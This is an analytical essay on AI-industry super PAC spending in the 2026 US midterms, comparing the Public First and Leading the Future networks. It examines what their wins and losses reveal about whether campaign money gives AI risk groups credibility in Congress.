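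The cryptocurrency industry had more reason to suffer, since the fraud took place in its own business. CoinDesk found that more than one in three members of Congress had received money from FTX or its executives. Yet Fortune (2023) reports that cryptocurrency firms spent $18.96 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, up from $16.1 million in the same period of 2022. Three years later the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the midterms. The industry still had other rich companies to pay for its lobbying, while Guarding Against Pandemics had relied on one family for money. The best-documented damage to the pandemic cause is therefore the loss of funding, which could also have happened if the donor had lost interest.

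### Public First and Leading the Future

AI companies and investors created or heavily funded the two main AI political spending networks in the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports a national AI framework that would override state laws. It had received about $125.8 million by October 29, 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Most of the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife.

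Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors and two super PACs, one for each party. Anthropic announced it had given $20 million, saying that vast resources had gone to groups opposing efforts to address what was at stake in AI and that it didn't want to sit on the sidelines. Another $30 million came from undisclosed sources, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Carson says employees of several other AI companies have also given.

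The networks differ less over policy than their advertisements suggest. In July, CNBC found that both accepted some safeguards and wanted to protect children online, and that even their positions on state laws were not complete opposites. Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted the article on its website. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, but LaCasse reports that in September the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

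| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Spending on federal races in filings to October 20 | $39 million, for groups favouring stricter rules | About $34 million |
| Share of that spent in primaries | 82% | 76% |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

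The totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit. The figures from filings are CNBC's, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The filings account for a little over 60% of what each network reportedly spent. The rest probably includes the final two weeks of the campaign, state races and general advertising. For example, an arm of Leading the Future spent more than $5 million praising data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas without endorsing anyone. CNBC's count for the groups favouring stricter rules may also include some that do not belong to Public First, in which case the filings would account for even less of Public First's reported spending.

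These are large sums for a single issue, but candidates had to worry about bigger spenders. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election.

### Three authors of state AI laws

Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York announced House campaigns in the same week of autumn 2025, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported. Both had written state AI safety bills. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first big target and spent $8.3 million against him in Manhattan's Democratic primary. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, 39% to 35%.

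Leading the Future got much less from this than the result suggests. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, the RAISE Act, and supports a moratorium on new data centers, so the district was choosing between two supporters of AI regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The attacks certainly made Bores famous, but his supporters outspent his attackers by nearly two to one, so his rise may be due as much to their $15 million as to the backlash.

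Leading the Future also lost some of its donors' goodwill over the race. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The race could discourage state legislators from writing AI laws, because they may face $8 million in attacks, or encourage them, because they may also receive $15 million in help and national attention.

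Wiener won in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who co-authored Colorado's AI law, won a House seat in that state, both with help from Public First. Their victories bring people who understand AI legislation into Congress, which could help AI risk groups more than many briefings would. But they are weak evidence on whether money buys credibility, because both men had worked on AI laws before Public First existed and did not need persuading. San Francisco would also have elected a Democrat without the money.

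### Why the number of wins says little

Leading the Future's 41 winners look better than Public First's ten, but many of the 41 were running in safe seats. Suppose a group endorses 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who have a 50% chance. It should expect 38 winners among the first group and four among the second, or 42 in all, before spending anything. The number that matters is

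seats gained = the sum, over all candidates, of (chance of winning with the money − chance without it)

A group that raised each of ten candidates' chances of winning from 50% to 60% would gain one seat on average. It would still expect to lose four of the races, and reporters would probably call its record mixed.

Nobody can observe what a candidate's chance of winning would have been without the money, but there are signs that it was high for many of Leading the Future's candidates. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises. Two of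 its Republican House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The national swing to the Democrats affected win rates as well. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates what share of each group's general-election spending supported the winning side. The share was 100% of $281.5 million for WinSenate, which supports Democrats, and 3% of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which supports Republicans. More persuasive advertising surely does not explain the whole gap, since a group that picked Democrats in close races at random would also have done well in 2026.

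Even where an AI super PAC network changed an election result, voters may not have been choosing an AI policy. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that a watchdog's library held more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs by August, and that most did not discuss AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. One, from an arm of Leading the Future, told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". The same network promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Funds that support both parties ordinarily do this, but it gives an aide little reason to trust what the network's lobbyists say about AI.

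Candidates did not always support their funders' positions after receiving their help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. McAdams won and then called for federal guardrails. The winning candidates Public First backed have so far stayed closer to its position. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, has promised federal standards for generative AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But Public First chose them partly because they already cared about the subject.

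### What legislators might conclude from the spending

Campaign money can make a group believable, but only about what it will do at the next election. A member who saw the Bores race has good evidence that both networks will spend heavily when an AI bill makes someone prominent. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of sponsoring such bills. If she is right, Public First's spending could be useful even when its candidates lose, because it shows nervous sponsors that they may get help too. This use of money would fit Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, since it helps existing allies.

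Foushee may be an example. She narrowly won her primary with Public First's help, and AI risk groups kept an ally who works on the issue. But her challenger came from the left of the party, where support for strict AI rules is strong, so her defeat might not have given the seat to someone who opposes regulation.

Voters' concern about AI may also have had much of the effect that the campaign money was meant to have. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that members would now be much more afraid of those voters than of pro-AI spending. If so, a member who sponsors an AI bill in 2027 may be responding to public opinion that neither network created.

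Campaign money may instead make AI risk groups look like lobbyists for Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as part of a small set of "Big AI" donors that has given more than $180 million in total. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White told NPR that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". An aide who agrees with her will see a safety group's argument for audits as one company's plan to burden another.

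This isn't entirely fair to Anthropic, which has supported rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. But it has commercial interests in the details, and in September it opposed a power to seek injunctions, which many people worried about catastrophe would want. Carson's two jobs make the groups harder to separate. After the election he celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although an AI company was his network's best-known donor. That same week his other group was helping to lead the letter against committee chairs who take money from the technology industry's super PACs. Opponents can easily point out the awkwardness, and, as with Open Philanthropy's fellows, the suspicion could spread to advocates who never took the money.

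Both effects are plausible, and they could happen in different offices or in the same one. A chief of staff may welcome Public First's support while a legislative assistant in the same office discounts every memo from a group connected with it.

### What the 120th Congress could reveal

To judge whether campaign money bought credibility, it will be most useful to watch members whom neither network supported and who had said little about AI before. Meetings will be poor evidence because donors get senior meetings whether or not anyone believes them. Bills from Wiener, Rutinel or Foushee will also be weak evidence, since all three would probably have introduced them anyway.

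| Situation | If the money showed that AI matters politically | If it made the groups look like another interest |
|---|---|---|
| A member whom neither network backed considers a strict AI bill | The member sponsors it and expects support against attacks | The member waits for experts with no tie to either network |
| An aide needs a fact about how a model was tested | The aide calls a group linked to Public First and uses the answer | The aide calls too, but has METR or a government office check the answer |
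| Anthropic and the AI risk groups disagree about a clause | The office treats them as separate and weighs the groups' reasons | The office assumes that the groups will come round to Anthropic's position |
| A Republican office receives a briefing from one of the groups | The office asks for more | The office asks who paid for it |

The dispute over injunctions would be an especially good test. If AI risk groups pressed for injunction power against Anthropic's wishes, and offices adopted their wording, it would be hard to argue that the groups were trusted only as the company's representatives. If the groups went quiet, aides would be right to see them as only that.

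Access alone can be enough for opponents of a bill, because a friendly member can delay its markup or weaken a clause. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which takes a new law and, as its spokesman pointed out, 60 votes in the Senate. If McAdams and the other Democrats it supports vote against overriding state laws, the network will have gained little from the advertisements it bought for them.

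Most of these signs will depend on what offices choose to reveal. An advocacy group could get better evidence by adapting Kalla and Broockman's method. It would send every office the same accurate technical note about an AI bill, tell a randomly chosen half about the group's connection to a super PAC, and count how many offices in each half used the note in questions, amendments or speeches without asking for another source. The group would have to be willing to publish an unflattering result and accept that the offices it hadn't told might feel misled when they learned about the connection.
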